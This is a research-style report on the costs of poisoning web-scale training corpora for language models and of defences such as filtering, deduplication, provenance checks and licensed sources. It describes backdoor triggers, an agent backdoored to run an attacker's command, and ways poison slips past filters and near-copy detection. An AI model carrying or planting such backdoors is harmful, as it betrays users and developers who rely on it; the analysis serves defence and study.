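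Finding backdoors requires a wider search of open corpora, for rare strings that appear on unrelated sites and are always followed by the same kind of odd text. Brandizzi's search for known domains took 1,482 processor hours, or about $74 at five cents an hour. A search for unknown triggers would cost more, but finding none in several years of crawls would be real evidence that attacks are rare. Finding a few would suggest that commercial corpora, which draw on much of the same web, contain others.

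Developers could help by publishing how many planted documents they have found and how they looked for them. Even a count of zero would be informative if they described the search. Evidence from the attackers' side would also help, particularly contracts or budgets showing that customers pay repeatedly for influence over training. Boasts like Dougan's are much weaker evidence because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues point out.

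## What do filtering and deduplication cost, and what do they stop?

Developers already clean every corpus before they train on it, so using that cleaning as a defence would add no cost. But it mostly misses poison, because developers built their filters to raise test scores or keep out dangerous knowledge. If they built a filter to catch poison, nearly everything it flagged would be harmless, because poisoned documents are so rare. Developers of English models usually have enough text to discard the flagged documents without checking them.

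### The price of reading everything

The cheapest filters are rules that count symbols, short lines, repeated phrases and the like. A small classifier costs more per document because it computes a score from the text, and a large language model costs far more than that. *Olmo 3* prices an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, at $2, which puts the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million. The estimates below use that December 2025 price and, as before, five cents an hour for each core of an ordinary processor.

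Filtering rules cost little per page, but they run first, on the full raw crawl. The *CCNet* (2019) pipeline cleaned one Common Crawl release in about nine hours on 5,000 cores. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic language models, reports 381 hours on 768 cores for 21 releases, less than a third as many core-hours per release. Both pipelines also removed duplicates and identified languages. At those two rates, cleaning the 104 releases behind Dolma 3 would cost between $72,000 and $234,000, or roughly 3% to 9% of the cost of training. Cleaning the Noor data used about a tenth as much electricity as training the 13-billion-parameter model, and slightly more than training the smallest one. Developers can spread the cost of cleaning by reusing the text for later models.

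A small classifier can cost less in total than the rules if it runs after them. To select educational pages from FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had Llama 3 70B, a large open model, score 460,000 pages, and then trained a small classifier to imitate its scores. Running the classifier on the whole corpus took 6,000 H100-hours, or $12,000. Training over 70 test models to compare ways of building the corpus took far more, about 80,000 H100-hours, or $160,000.

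*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the best accounting of the computation a safety filter needs. The filter removed text on biological threats from 550 billion tokens of training data. A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. Only documents with at least two of them, 8.42% of the pretraining set, went to a classifier. The whole effort took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About 70% of that was one-off work, such as having a larger model label and rewrite examples. Filtering should take a smaller percentage for larger models, because they need more computation to train on each token while the filter needs the same amount.

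However, developers pay for chips by the hour, regardless of how much computation the chips do. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 H100-hours. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a model of this size on 138 billion tokens takes 3,700 H100-hours, so 550 billion tokens would take about 14,700. By that estimate, filtering used nearly a fifth as many H100-hours as training. The H100s probably sat idle for much of the filtering run while ordinary processors searched for keywords, so a better-organised run could cost far less.

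Having a large language model read all the text is far more expensive. A model needs about a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained at 1,960 tokens a second on each H100. At the same efficiency, a 70-billion-parameter model would read about 2,700 tokens a second on each H100 and need about 840,000 H100-hours to read Dolma 3's pool of web text.

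| Filter | Text processed | Computing time | Cost | Share of Olmo 3's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication, CCNet | One crawl | 45,000 core-hours | $2,250 | 0.08% |
| Rules and deduplication, Noor | 21 crawls | 293,000 core-hours | $14,600 | 0.5% |
| Keywords and classifier for biological threats | 550 billion tokens | 2,880 H100-hours | $5,760 | 0.2% |
| Educational classifier for FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 H100-hours | $12,000 | 0.4% |
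| Reader with 1 billion parameters (estimate) | 8.14 trillion tokens | 12,000 H100-hours | $24,000 | 0.9% |
| Reader with 70 billion parameters (estimate) | 8.14 trillion tokens | 840,000 H100-hours | $1.7 million | 61% |

Developers do spend that much when it improves the model. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Ai2 used about 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer's AMD chips, which are less powerful than H100s, to generate synthetic training text for Olmo 3. That work emitted slightly more carbon than all the final training runs combined.

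But filtering documents with a large language model doesn't seem to improve the trained model more than a simple classifier does, so a developer would be paying the extra only for security. Li, Fang and colleagues compared ways of choosing documents by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection, at about $480 per model. With rules and deduplication alone, the model scored 27.5 on a set of 22 tests. Asking a language model whether each document was useful raised the score to 28.6, while a classifier that looks only at words and word pairs raised it to 30.2. Keeping only the best-linked fifth of pages would hinder an attacker with new sites, but it lowered the score to 26.1.

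### Fluent mistakes pass

Quality filters test a document's form, so they can't be expected to catch false content. Zhang and colleagues checked this with Poison Fountain's output. Three people examined a sample by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the code documents and in 65.2% of those that StarCoder2's filters kept, so filtering barely changed the error rate.

Some filters even rated the faulty text above real pages. FineWeb's educational classifier gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's own pages. The classifier behind DCLM-baseline scored 42.6% of it above the cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. Poison Fountain's text mostly imitates technical documentation, which looks educational. FineWeb's full recipe kept 13.0% of the imitation documentation but only 0.3% of the real documentation that Zhang and colleagues used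 for comparison.

Three published poisoning attacks also went through the filters, each alongside a clean copy of the same data. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests more of the poisoned version survived. Adding a rare trigger word to film reviews lowered the survival rate by 3.4 points, but only because of a test for unpredictable wording that published filtering recipes leave out.

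Filtering by meaning would help only if the model doing it could judge meaning accurately. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same error-finding instructions as human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.92. Stronger models would presumably do better, but larger models cost more to run on a whole corpus.

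### Filters tested against poison

Most recent tests of poison filters use the smaller datasets of post-training, and the results are poor. One common filter removes the text that a language model predicts least well, on the assumption that poisoned text reads oddly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on poisoned examples disguised as useful practice for benchmarks, with the filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. Deleting 5% of the data at random would remove about 5% of the poisoned examples, but the filter caught 2.8% in one dataset and none of those triggered by a meaning instead of a fixed word.

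A second filter in the same study flagged answers that a model still predicted badly after training on the poisoned data. The poisoned answers were nearly always easier to predict than the clean ones, so a filter that removed the easiest answers would have separated the two almost perfectly. But the developer would have needed to know in advance that the poisoned answers would be easier, and on another dataset, the same rule could delete mostly good, simple answers.

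*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

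Filters work much better at retrieval than on training data. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) reports catching over 90% of poisoned documents. Its filter looks for words that don't fit their context, and an attacker who wants a page to come up for a particular question often has to use many of them. Text planted for training doesn't have to match a question, so it need not contain such words. The retrieval filter also checks only the few documents found for each question, so a modest rate of false alarms does little harm. Even so, *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which describes another retrieval filter, warns that false alerts outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

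### 250 poisoned documents in a billion

Poison may be extremely rare in a training corpus. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches all of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the clean ones. That filter would be much better than any tested above on training data, but it would still flag a million clean documents, and only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned.

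If people read each flagged document for one minute, the review would take about 16,700 hours and cost $250,000 at $15 an hour. The table shows how this depends on the false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that the filter wrongly flags:

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Hours to review all flagged documents | Cost at $15 an hour | Clean data lost if the developer discards them |
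|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 833,000 | $12.5 million | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 16,700 | $250,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 171 | $2,560 | 0.001% |
| One in 4 million | 250 | 8 | $125 | Almost none |

The last row is the only one where a document under review has an even chance of being poisoned, and no ordinary test could confirm a false-positive rate that low. A filter that makes no mistakes on 2,000 clean documents, the usual sample size in Zhang and colleagues' study, could still have a false-positive rate of 0.15%. Measuring the rate also requires data known to be clean. *TraceGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for poisoned pictures and captions, includes runs on collections with no planted poison, where every removal is a mistake. Combining several warning signs didn't eliminate these mistakes.

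The filter for biological threats shows the same effect on real data. On test sets where dangerous papers were common, 44% to 58% of the documents its keyword list flagged were dangerous. The list flagged 8.42% of documents in the pretraining corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier on these at an ordinary threshold, it classified only about one in nine as dangerous.

Still, the developer can discard every flagged document without having reviewers check which ones are poisoned. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this loses 0.1% of the data. Ai2 could easily have accepted that loss in Dolma 3, because its final mix used only about a third of the web documents that survived deduplication.

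A filter that catches a share *d* of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to get 1/(1 − *d*) times as many past the other filters, so it doesn't have to be perfect to help. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 didn't, so catching 60% would stop an attacker who planned for exactly 250. An attacker who knew about the filter would plan for 625 instead. The keyword list found 98% of the dangerous papers in its tests. At that rate, the attacker would need 12,500 documents, raising the earlier estimate of $63 for comments to about $3,100.

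No one has shown a 98% detection rate for poison in a web corpus. O'Brien and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they built their biological filter, and they drew its keyword list from 15,231 papers on the subject. The list also kept computing costs low, since more than nine in ten documents never reached the classifier. A poison filter would lack this advantage and have to examine every document closely, because a trigger can be any string on any subject.

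### When throwing text away is cheap

Discarding even a large share of general English text does little harm. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the shorter stage that followed. The model averaged 55.5% on general tests, compared with 56.1% without filtering, while its score on questions about biological threats fell from 39.7% to 29.9%. Adding the classifier in both stages spared many harmless documents, and the general average was then 57.4%. The small differences between these general averages may be due to chance.

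Penedo and colleagues found that discarding text can improve a model's test scores. Three rules that removed about 22% of FineWeb's tokens raised average scores by about 1%. A classifier for educational content then removed more than 90% of the corpus, and a model trained on the remainder scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

But averages don't show how unevenly filtering affects different topics and languages. The educational selection contained less about business, law, entertainment and travel than FineWeb as a whole. A model trained on it was better at predicting academic papers and clearly worse at predicting Reddit posts. A poison filter's mistakes could be just as uneven. If a quarter of the million wrongly flagged documents were in a language with only 500,000 documents, that language would lose half of them. A developer should measure losses by language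 and topic before discarding anything.

For a small language, human review is often the better choice. Take a language with 100,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 clean documents along with the poisoned ones. One person could read all 350 in six hours, for less than $90. The developer would need a filter that works in that language and a reviewer who can read it, and both may be hard to find. Protection also matters more for small languages, because far fewer planted documents can make up a large share of their text.

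Developers may also skip deduplication to avoid losing scarce text. *CulturaX* (2023), which built a corpus in 167 languages, deduplicated only the languages that had more than 100,000 documents after cleaning, to keep more text in the smaller ones. An attacker could therefore have posted the same document many times in nearly half the languages without deduplication removing the copies.

### How software finds near-copies

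Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. Finding pages that differ by a few words requires measuring similarity. FineWeb's software lists every run of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A 500-word page has 496 runs, and replacing ten scattered words changes up to 50 of them. If all 50 change, the old and new versions share 446 of 546 distinct runs, so *s* is about 0.82.

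Comparing every pair is impractical, since the 12.8 billion documents that reached this step in Dolma 3 make about 80 billion billion pairs. The standard shortcut is MinHash. It uses a hash function to turn each run of words in a document into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is *s*. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature that the software can look up quickly.

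FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as near-copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance that a given group agrees completely is *s*⁸. In general, with *b* groups of *r* numbers each,

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus whose makers explain the method in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), used 450 groups of 20. The formula gives these results for the two settings:

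| Similarity *s* | FineWeb: 14 groups of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Almost 100% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.30 | 0.09% | Almost 0% |

RefinedWeb's setting requires 80 times as many hashes and has a sharper cutoff around 75% similarity. The sharper cutoff is partly a disadvantage against poison because it lets through more loosely reworded copies.

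The software also chains matches together. If A matches B and B matches C, it puts all three in one cluster and keeps only one, even if A and C don't match. Documents in a large family of similar texts are therefore more likely to be removed than the table suggests, because each can match any of the others. A family of 250 documents has 31,125 pairs. If every pair had a similarity of 0.3, FineWeb's setting would match about 29 pairs on average, so it would remove at most about 29 documents.

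When a program generates each text separately, the texts usually have even less in common. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and 98% were unique. They also found 525 pages from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes maze in Common Crawl's archives, and deduplication removed only 16 of them. Another crawler trap reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, and deduplication cut its 179 captured pages to 55.

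### What deduplication costs both sides

Finding near-copies is cheap for the developer. In *PUFFER* (2026), a test of faster methods, the standard methods took 3.1 to 3.5 hours on 25 million documents, running as a single process. At that speed, all 12.8 billion documents would take 1,600 to 1,800 hours and cost less than $100 at five cents an hour. The true cost would be higher because a larger collection needs far more memory. Newer methods reduce that problem. *LSHBloom* (2024) describes a method that deduplicated a large collection in three hours, compared with 37 for ordinary MinHash.

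Many developers keep deduplication manageable by splitting the corpus and looking for near-copies only within each part. Ai2 used 32 parts for Dolma 3. If 250 near-copies had been spread randomly across those parts, about 32 would have remained, one per part, instead of one in total. That is still well below the 100 documents that were too few to plant a backdoor.

FineWeb's method lets through more of an attacker's copies, because it removes near-copies only within each crawl. A page captured in ten crawls can appear ten times, so an attacker could supply 250 documents by keeping 25 different pages online for ten crawls. Repeated copies may be less effective than 250 different texts, but nobody seems to have tested this.

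Penedo and colleagues decided against removing near-copies across all 96 crawls because doing so left only 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and models trained on them did worse. In the oldest crawls, it removed up to 90% of the text. For one crawl from 2013, they trained one model on the remaining text and another on the removed text, and the model trained on the removed text did better. Pages that stay online for years are often good, so stricter deduplication can reduce the quality of the data as well as the quantity.

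Near-copy detection doesn't catch the same short comment posted on 250 different pages, because the software compares whole pages and the pages still differ. Removing repeated lines throughout the corpus would catch it, but when Penedo and colleagues tried that, they lost 77.8% of their tokens and the models got worse.

Some deduplication software compares meaning instead of wording, so it could catch a message that an attacker had rewritten 250 times. It doesn't use much more energy. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a model for manufacturing text, reports 1.5 kilowatt-hours for this kind of deduplication and 1.1 for MinHash. However, legitimate pages often make the same point too, so this method can remove them as well. In Li, Fang and colleagues' comparison, removing documents with similar meanings lowered the test score slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1. The method would also miss a comment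 posted on 250 unrelated pages if it compared whole pages.

Deduplication therefore forces an attacker to produce 250 different texts instead of publishing one page 250 times. At the prices given earlier, this adds about $31,500 to the cost of the attack if a content mill writes the texts, but less than $20 if a language model does.

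## What does it cost to track where the data came from?

A filter uses a document's text to decide whether to keep it, so it can miss a well-written falsehood. Provenance is evidence about the document's source: the address it came from, when the crawler fetched it, who controlled the address at the time, and whether the page has changed since an earlier copy. A developer can check all of this without judging what the page says.

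Knowing where a page came from doesn't show that it is true, because an honest site can be mistaken or can carry a stranger's comment. Content credentials are signed records of who made a file and how they edited it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, warns that these records don't establish whether the content is true either.

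Provenance checks can still make an attack more expensive, because the attacker needs a page with the right history as well as the right text. The table lists the main checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with estimated costs for a corpus like Dolma 3 or a recent Common Crawl release.

| Measure | What it stops | Estimated cost | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording address and time | Nothing alone, but makes later removal possible | About $30 a month | None |
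| Public log of the dataset | Different users receiving different data | About $14 a month | None |
| Separating comments from main text | Most planted comments | Close to zero | Readers' discussions |
| Comparing two copies of a page | Text that somebody removes between copies | Up to about $2,250 per crawl | 23% to 35% of a crawl's pages, if each needs an earlier copy |
| Checking for new domain owners | Poison on re-registered domains | $27,000 to $37,000 per check | Honest sites on re-registered domains |
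| Requiring agreement between sites | Claims that appear on only one site | $24,000 to $1.7 million | Anything only one site reports |
| Using only approved or licensed sources | Pages from unknown sites | Up to thousands of dollars per million tokens | Most of the web |

### Records and public logs

Common Crawl's index already lists the address and capture time of every page. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, hosts a copy of the index that anyone can search from a laptop without downloading the pages. A developer only has to keep each record attached to its document during cleaning. If each record takes 150 bytes, the records for the 9.7 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication take up about 1.5 terabytes. Storing them costs a little over $30 a month at Amazon's September 2026 list price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte.

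These records let a developer who learns about a malicious site find its pages and delete them before the next training run. They also show which existing models were trained on those pages, which is otherwise hard to determine. They don't stop poisoned pages from being collected.

A public log also proves that everyone has the same dataset. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) explains that Certificate Transparency's logs are append-only, so nobody can alter or remove an old entry without being noticed.

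The log uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one top hash remains. Changing any entry changes the top hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash from each level, and the user recomputes the top hash. According to *Right to History*, proving that an entry is in a log of 80 million events takes only 3 kilobytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 9.7 billion documents would need about seven more hashes, or 224 bytes. The whole tree would take up about 620 gigabytes and cost $14 a month to store.

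Such a log would expose a maintainer who gave one user a poisoned version of a dataset and everyone else a clean one, but it would not detect a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer logged it. A commercial developer could publish only the top hash, which reveals none of the text. An auditor could later use that hash to confirm that the developer had handed over the real training corpus.

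Recording the training process as well costs much more. *Atlas* (2025) describes a prototype that logs datasets, processing steps and models, and runs the software in protected hardware so the training company can't falsify the record. In preliminary tests on small models, it added less than 8% to the cost of training. For the largest Olmo 3 model, 8% would be $220,000. Most of that expense would protect against tampering inside the training company, but the attackers discussed here are outsiders who don't need to tamper there.

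### Comments and earlier copies

Graf and colleagues suggest that text extractors separate comments from the page's own text. A developer could then remove all the comments or filter them more strictly. Removing them costs almost nothing because popular extractors already have a setting for it. If the extractor missed one comment in ten, an attacker would pay about $630 instead of $63 to have 250 comments survive, assuming one cent per post.

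Discarding comments leaves a news article intact but removes most of a forum's text. Filtering comments separately from the rest of the page would keep more of this material. It would also give attackers a reason to write more fluently, because the filter would score each comment on its own and favour fluent ones.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as risky. A developer could keep only passages that appear in two successive copies, which gives moderators time to remove a bad comment, much as a delayed snapshot does for Wikipedia. Ai2's rule for near-copies, by contrast, keeps the newest copy, which includes the comments that moderators have had the least time to remove.

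Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists the crawl's extracted text at about 6.3 terabytes compressed, which we estimate would cost about $140 a month to store at Amazon's standard price. Storing the full pages would cost about $2,000 a month at that price, or less than $100 in Amazon's cheapest archive class. A developer can avoid these costs by using Common Crawl's free copies. The comparison should take less computing than CCNet's entire cleaning process, which cost about $2,250 per crawl.

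The larger drawback is lost data. In the June crawl, 479 million of 2.10 billion pages (23%) were at addresses Common Crawl had never visited, so there were no earlier copies to compare them with. The share was 31% in May, according to Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), and 35% in November. A developer could hold new pages back until the next crawl, but the crawler doesn't return to all of them.

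The gain is also limited, because many planted comments will still be there a month later. If moderators removed 30% of them between crawls, the attacker's cost would rise only from $63 to $90. A developer can't treat every large change as suspicious either, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, there is no realistic limit on how much a legitimate page changes between versions.

### Domains with new owners

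A change of owner is a more useful warning sign. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that continue to trust a domain after its owner has lost it. One was Maven Central, a public library of Java software. It lets people publish under a domain's name once they have proved that they control the domain, and it never checks again. By March 2026, the original owner had lost the domain behind 4,842 of its 31,853 domain-based names (15.2%). The problem is less common with website certificates because they expire, usually after 90 days. Only about 2.7% of certificates for newly registered domains were affected.

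URL-list datasets have the same weakness as Maven Central because their makers check each address only once and the list never expires. A simple remedy would be an expiry date, after which the download software would refuse to use the list until somebody rechecked the domains. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that Maven Central's links usually broke just after an anniversary of the domain's registration, when the owner had not renewed it, and concluded that yearly checks would be most efficient.

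For such a list, the check takes one lookup per domain. RDAP, the public lookup service for domain registrations, normally returns the date when the current registration began. If that date is later than the date of the list, the domain has lapsed since the list was made, and the user can skip its pictures. This would discard far fewer pictures than checking SHA-256 hashes. For a text corpus, the developer can compare the registration date with the dates of the site's earlier captures in Common Crawl's index.

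Commercial lookups cost about a tenth of a cent each. In late 2026, dns.tools charged $0.80 to $1.25 per thousand, depending on the plan, and DataForSEO's *Whois API* charged $1.10 per thousand for large orders. Checking the 33.6 million registered domains in the June crawl would cost about $27,000 to $37,000, or around 1% of the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model. Checking LAION-400M's 5.6 million domains would cost between $4,500 and $6,200, and its makers could share the results with every user. A developer could pay less by querying registries directly, but this would be slower because registries limit the rate of queries. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues had made 149 million successful queries this way since 2023.

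The main objection is that ownership records are incomplete. Registries don't publish a domain's full history, so the researchers had to reconstruct it from registration dates and daily records of which domains were active. They usually treated an absence of at least 80 days from the daily records as a lapse, because an expired domain typically takes about that long to pass through the grace periods before deletion. Some country registries provide even less. Estonia's .ee has no RDAP service, and Germany's .de omits registration dates.

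A sale is harder to detect than a lapse because the registration date stays the same when an owner sells a domain directly. The owner's name rarely helps, because registries have hidden most owner details since the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, took effect. An attacker could pass the check by buying a name that has never lapsed, including some of the expired names that registrars sell before releasing them. But the attacker would have to pay resale prices, and the median .com on Sedo costs more than 50 times the minimum price of a new registration.

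Technical changes can reveal some of these sales. *DomainHarvester* (2024) describes how to build a list of trustworthy domains, leaving out any whose name servers changed between the two latest checks. Name servers are the machines that direct visitors to a site, and a new owner often replaces them. Honest owners also change them when they switch hosting companies, so this rule discards some good sites.

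### Agreement between sites

A comment on a long-established site passes every ownership check, even if it is false. Carlini and colleagues suggest catching false claims, wherever they appear, by relying on agreement between websites. For example, a developer could accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many sites. The developer would have to count the sites before deduplication, which deletes the repeated copies.

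Matching identical captions is cheap, but matching claims that are worded differently requires a program that can interpret them. The range in the table is the earlier estimate for running a small or a large language model over Dolma 3's web text. Comparing the claims would add to that cost.

A rule requiring a claim to appear on five sites would raise the price of planting it in a blog network from about $6 to $30, at the prices Van Goethem and colleagues paid. It would not raise the price for an attacker who already planned to post the same claim on 250 sites. The sites would also have to be independent, which is difficult to verify when ownership records are hidden. A program that only counts domains would treat the Pravda network's 150 domains as 150 sources. Developers could look for telltale patterns of links, as Van Goethem and colleagues did to identify link sellers' networks.

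The rule works worst where poison is most effective. Suppose only one honest page describes a small company, and an attacker posts a false story about it on five sites. A rule that requires five sites to agree would delete the honest page and keep the false story. It would also remove original reporting that nobody had repeated. It is therefore safer to give a document more weight when other sites agree with it than to delete it when they don't. No study seems to have measured how much of a web corpus would be lost by requiring agreement.

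### Approved and licensed sources

The strictest option is to train only on sources the developer has approved. This excludes cheap new sites and blog networks, but also most of the text. Common Crawl supplies 76% of the tokens in Dolma 3's training mix. Much of the rest is code that anyone can upload to GitHub and PDFs that Ai2's crawler found on the web. Papers from arXiv, a moderated research archive, and text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks together provide about 53 billion tokens, or 0.9% of the mix.

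Approved lists also favour large publishers. When Li, Fang and colleagues kept only the best-linked pages, their model's test scores fell. The harm could be greater for smaller languages. State media already supply a sizeable share of the Uyghur text in FineWeb's multilingual data, and a list that approved only established news organisations would probably increase that share. *DomainHarvester* tries to avoid the bias towards large publishers by looking for trustworthy domains that few people visit, but it tests how owners maintain their sites, not whether they publish the truth.

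A developer can add approved sources by paying for them. Few of these deals have public prices. In May 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. If the deal covers 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, the price is about $25,000 per million tokens. Cleaning Dolma 3's crawled web text costs one to three cents per million tokens by the estimates above for CCNet and Noor, and Common Crawl charges nothing for the pages.

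The licensed text is thus roughly a million times as expensive. This comparison overstates the price of training data, because OpenAI also bought the right to show News Corp's articles in ChatGPT's answers. But even if the archive were ten times larger and training accounted for only a tenth of the payment, the price would be $250 per million tokens. Replacing all 4.51 trillion web tokens in Dolma 3's mix at that rate would cost more than $1.1 billion, about 400 times the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model. No group of publishers is known to have that much text to sell.

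A licence can be good protection for a smaller amount of text. The publisher can deliver its archive directly, so the developer doesn't depend on domains that may have lapsed or on what a page contained when the crawler visited. In principle, the publisher's editors have also checked the text.

Licensing a platform's text gives much weaker protection when strangers write it. Reddit disclosed in its February 2024 stock market filing that it had signed two- to three-year data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total. These contracts establish that the text came from Reddit and that the buyer may use it, but not that it is true. r/poisonai, the forum where users invented the president's death from rabies, is also on Reddit, so a licensed copy could contain the same poison as a crawled one unless Reddit or the buyer removes that forum's posts.

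### Official advice and what developers have done

Guidance from NSA and other agencies describes both split-view and frontrunning poisoning and repeats Carlini and colleagues' figures of $60 and 6.5%. The agencies advise developers to record every change to their data in a signed, append-only database. They want the makers of URL lists to publish hashes, periodically download the listed material again, and certify as far as they can that it contained nothing malicious at publication.

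Crawled text is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editor to catch bad changes. For such text, the agencies recommend checking for agreement across websites. They also say that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until a better system of trust exists. Taken literally, this would rule out most small developers, and even large ones can't verify billions of pages. The agencies concede that prescribing precise filtering methods at this scale is impractical.

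They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. This advice already looks doubtful, because extra clean text made almost no difference in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment, published later in 2025.

There is little evidence that the guidance has changed how developers build corpora. Maintainers of six of the ten image datasets in Carlini and colleagues' study added hashes, but before the agencies published their advice. For text, Graf and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that current pipelines still mostly assess whole documents and don't distinguish a site's own words from its visitors' comments. Commercial developers may do more, but they publish too little about their data for outsiders to tell.

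## Which side has the cost advantage?

An attacker can get a few hundred documents into a web corpus for less than most defences cost a developer. But the attacker benefits only if those documents change a released model in a way the attacker values. A fair comparison therefore also includes the value of that change to the attacker, the chance of achieving it, and the developer's loss if the attack succeeds.

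### When an attack pays

On average, an attack pays when

*q* × *V* > *F* + *c* × *n*/*p*

The right-hand side is the attacker's total cost, which is a fixed cost *F* plus a cost *c* for each of the *n*/*p* attempts it takes to get *n* documents into the corpus. On the left-hand side, *V* is what the planted behaviour is worth to the attacker if people use a model that has it, and *q* is the chance that they do.

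In the cases below, posting a comment costs one cent and about 4% of comments survive data processing. The fixed cost is $4,100, which covers $100 of software and a week of a skilled programmer's time. Optimising the poison might add a little to that cost. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that choosing the most effective poisoned examples for one small benchmark took about 76 GPU-hours, or roughly $150 at $2 an hour, though that attack targeted a fine-tuning service.

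| Aim | What must reach training | What the attacker must publish | Total bill | Value needed if *q* is 50% | Value needed if *q* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 6,300 comments | $4,200 | $8,300 | $83,000 |
| Preference for one company | 10,400 comments (520,000 tokens) | 260,000 comments | $6,700 | $13,400 | $134,000 |
| Agent runs a command | 500,000 documents (100 million tokens) | 12.6 million comments | $130,000 | $260,000 | $2.6 million |
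| General damage | 59 billion tokens | 450 million pages | $78 million | $156 million | $1.6 billion |

Labour and software make up 98% of the cost of the gibberish backdoor, which makes a chatbot produce nonsense whenever somebody types a secret phrase. The attack is cheap because this behaviour is so simple, but the simplicity also limits its value, and few people would pay even $8,300 for it.

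A backdoor that makes an agent run the attacker's script could be worth much more. If each compromised machine is worth $10 to a criminal and *q* is 10%, the criminal would need about 130,000 machines to break even. In the largest model tested, the ordinary trigger worked about half the time on a single try, so roughly 256,000 users would each have to encounter it once. A popular agent has that many users, but the campaign would put comments on about one in six of the suitable pages in a whole crawl, and somebody would probably notice.

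It is less clear whether poisoning would pay when the goal is to promote a company. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, 520,000 poisoned tokens left a shift of 2.3 percentage points after fine-tuning. Suppose a million people a year ask the model to choose between two companies, the poison changes 2.3% of the answers, and one changed answer in a hundred leads to a sale with a profit of $100. The attack would earn $23,000 a year, so it would pay if *q* were above 29%. However, a shift that small could be due to chance, in which case the attack would earn nothing. The company could instead pay for articles that assistants find through search, and see the result within days.

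General damage costs the most because the amount of poisoned text required grows with the corpus. Generating the text would cost about $113,000, but the attacker must also host 450 million pages. Common Crawl's November release averaged 64 pages per registered domain, so the attacker would need about 7 million domains at $11.17 each. Spreading the pages over ten monthly crawls might cut the domain cost to $8 million. General damage is also harder to hide than a backdoor because it lowers the model's performance on ordinary text.

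### What a developer should spend

The Gordon-Loeb model, a much-discussed tool in the economics of security, covers the developer's side. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it, an organisation starts with a probability *v* of suffering a loss *L*. Spending an amount *z* on security lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The organisation should choose the *z* that minimises

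*z* + *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L*

A defender should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. For a wide range of functions *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the original expected loss *vL*. Researchers have since found functions for which the best amount is higher, so the 37% limit is only a guide.

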